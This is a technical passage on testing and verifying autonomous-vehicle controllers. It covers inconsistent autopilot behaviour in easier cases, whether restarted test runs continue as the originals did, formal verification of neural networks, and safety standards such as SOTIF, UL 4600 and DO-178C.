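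The percentages are too low in another respect, because Li and colleagues count failures at the switch from waiting to going separately. InterFuser waits safely at a gap of 5 metres but crashes at 7.5. The larger gap is the easier case, since every response that is safe at 5 metres is also safe at 7.5. If a safe wait counts as a pass, these crashes also break the condition.

Apollo was also inconsistent in a less dangerous way. In 12.7% of the merge tests, it waited although it had merged safely in a harder case. Even two equally hard tests can have different results. In their 2024 tests of modular autopilots, Li and colleagues rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map. The distances and speeds stayed the same, but an autopilot could pass in one direction and fail in the other.

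The hardest cases remain a good place to look for failures, but a controller that passes them still needs to be tested on easier ones. A tester can add easier cases at random, but the conclusion is then statistical.

### Does a restarted run continue in the same way?

Suppose a car brakes from 30 metres per second, slows to 27.5, then 25, then 20, and stops just in front of an obstacle. A tester might conclude that the car can also stop if a test begins at any of these intermediate points. Li and colleagues call a controller determinate if a run restarted partway through continues as the original did.

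For braking, let V(v, x) be the speed that remains after the car has braked from speed v over a distance x. Determinacy then requires

V(v, x₁ + x₂) = V(V(v, x₁), x₂)

so braking without interruption must have the same result as braking over x₁ metres, restarting the test and braking over another x₂ metres. A constant braking rate meets this condition. At 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. After 17.5 metres it has slowed to 15 metres per second and has 22.5 metres left, which is exactly the distance it needs if it starts braking at 15.

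Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL met the condition for braking. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started braking at that speed than when it had already braked down to it from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. In the example with the obstacle, Apollo would therefore pass the test from 30 metres per second, but hit the obstacle if the test began at the point where it had slowed to 27.5.

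No autopilot met the corresponding condition for acceleration. In one test, CARLA's built-in autopilot approached a yield sign at 5 metres per second, with the arriving car 27.6 metres from the junction, and crossed safely. It had reached 6.3 metres per second after 2.7 metres, when the arriving car was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from these values, the autopilot accelerated less strongly and the cars collided.

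These results may reflect normal braking rather than a fault in the controller. Brakes take time to reach full force, and a controller may increase its braking command gradually. If the starting state of a test included the current braking command, some of the differences might disappear.

The practical problem remains, because testers usually set only positions and speeds. It also affects methods that cut a dangerous moment out of a long drive and rerun it. For a neural network with memory, the full starting state would include all the numbers it has stored, and testers have no simple way to choose realistic values for them.

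### Building controllers that are easier to test

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should build autopilots to be rational and determinate, since testers otherwise cannot obtain the guarantees that a safety-critical system needs. For determinacy, they propose a controller that calculates each step only from the present:

next state of the car = π(current state of the car, current state of its surroundings)

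where π is a fixed function. A restarted run then continues as before, provided that the two states include everything π uses. A controller may still need to remember earlier images, for example to estimate how fast another car is moving. It could include that estimate in the current state, where a tester can see and set it.

Rationality is harder to build in. A rule such as "go only if the gap is at least 10 metres" is rational when the measured gap is correct, because a larger gap can never change the decision from going to waiting. Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how developers could guarantee this for an end-to-end network.

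The benefit would be a coverage figure that supports conclusions about untested cases. Suppose a controller has both properties, and starting faster never makes it take longer to reach the merge. If it passes the hardest tests at 3 and 4 metres per second, the tester can also accept many cases with speeds in between. The gap must be at least the one required at 3 metres per second, because a slower car takes longer to merge. The distance to the front vehicle must be at least the one required at 4, because a faster car needs more room to stop. Coverage is then

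(cases accepted from the test results) / (all cases in which the car can go first safely)

and testing more speeds raises it. Coverage of road situations supports no such conclusions.

Sifakis, who helped to develop critical configuration testing, has since become more explicit about its limits. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he writes that the failures in easier cases call into question the value of worst-case testing for AI systems. He suggests designing systems with an explicit store of knowledge about traffic rules, the surroundings and the vehicle's own abilities, which could help testers choose situations and judge decisions. He describes this as a direction for research, not a proven solution.

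### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once, so it does not need to generalise from individual tests. For a network on its own, it can prove, for example, that no small change to a particular image will alter the network's answer. The benchmarks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include the image network VGG-16, which belongs to a family of networks with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*). But a proof about one image does not establish that a car will avoid a collision. To prove that, the calculation must also follow the car's motion over time. The method of Akinwande and colleagues links one copy of the network for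 every time step, so following a 100-unit cruise-control network for 50 steps involves 5,000 units. The cruise-control networks described earlier, with roughly 100 to 250 units and a few numbers as input, give an idea of the size that such analysis can handle. The result holds for the chosen starting states, the chosen period and the mathematical model of the car. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the size of networks and the limited range of properties that tools can express as open problems. A statement such as "every image that contains a pedestrian" has no exact mathematical definition that a tool could use.

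### Test suites in safety standards

Under safety standards, test results are only part of the evidence that a system is safe. SOTIF, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise without any fault, such as a sensor misreading a scene. Under UL 4600, the developer of an autonomous product makes a structured argument that it is safe. Li and colleagues describe both as conceptual frameworks for improving safety assessments and tests. Both involve analysing how a system could fail, what makes a failure more likely and how to reduce the risk. This analysis can reveal gaps in a scenario suite, for instance if the list of possible failures includes missing a cyclist but no test includes a cyclist.

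A supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C accepts formal methods for verifying code. Eder and colleagues argue that a complete test suite counts as a formal method because passing it proves that the code is correct. Their argument depends on inspecting the source code for states and conditions, so it applies to a conventional supervisor but not to a neural network.

Before an authority can give credit for simulated tests, the developer also has to explain why the simulator is an accurate enough copy of the real vehicle and its surroundings. According to Gleirscher and Peleska, standards for safety-critical systems require evidence that the testing tools do not hide errors. A simulator that failed to report some collisions would be a serious problem, however many scenarios the controller had passed.

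Sifakis argues that giving an automated car the same driving test as a person would not be enough. The test covers only a few situations, and it works for people because examiners can assume that a human driver understands traffic rules, anticipates others' intentions and can use judgement in situations the test did not include. They cannot assume this of a neural controller, especially given the failures in easier cases.

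Li and colleagues say such critical systems must fail no more than about once in 100 million hours of operation. Demonstrating this with random tests alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car.
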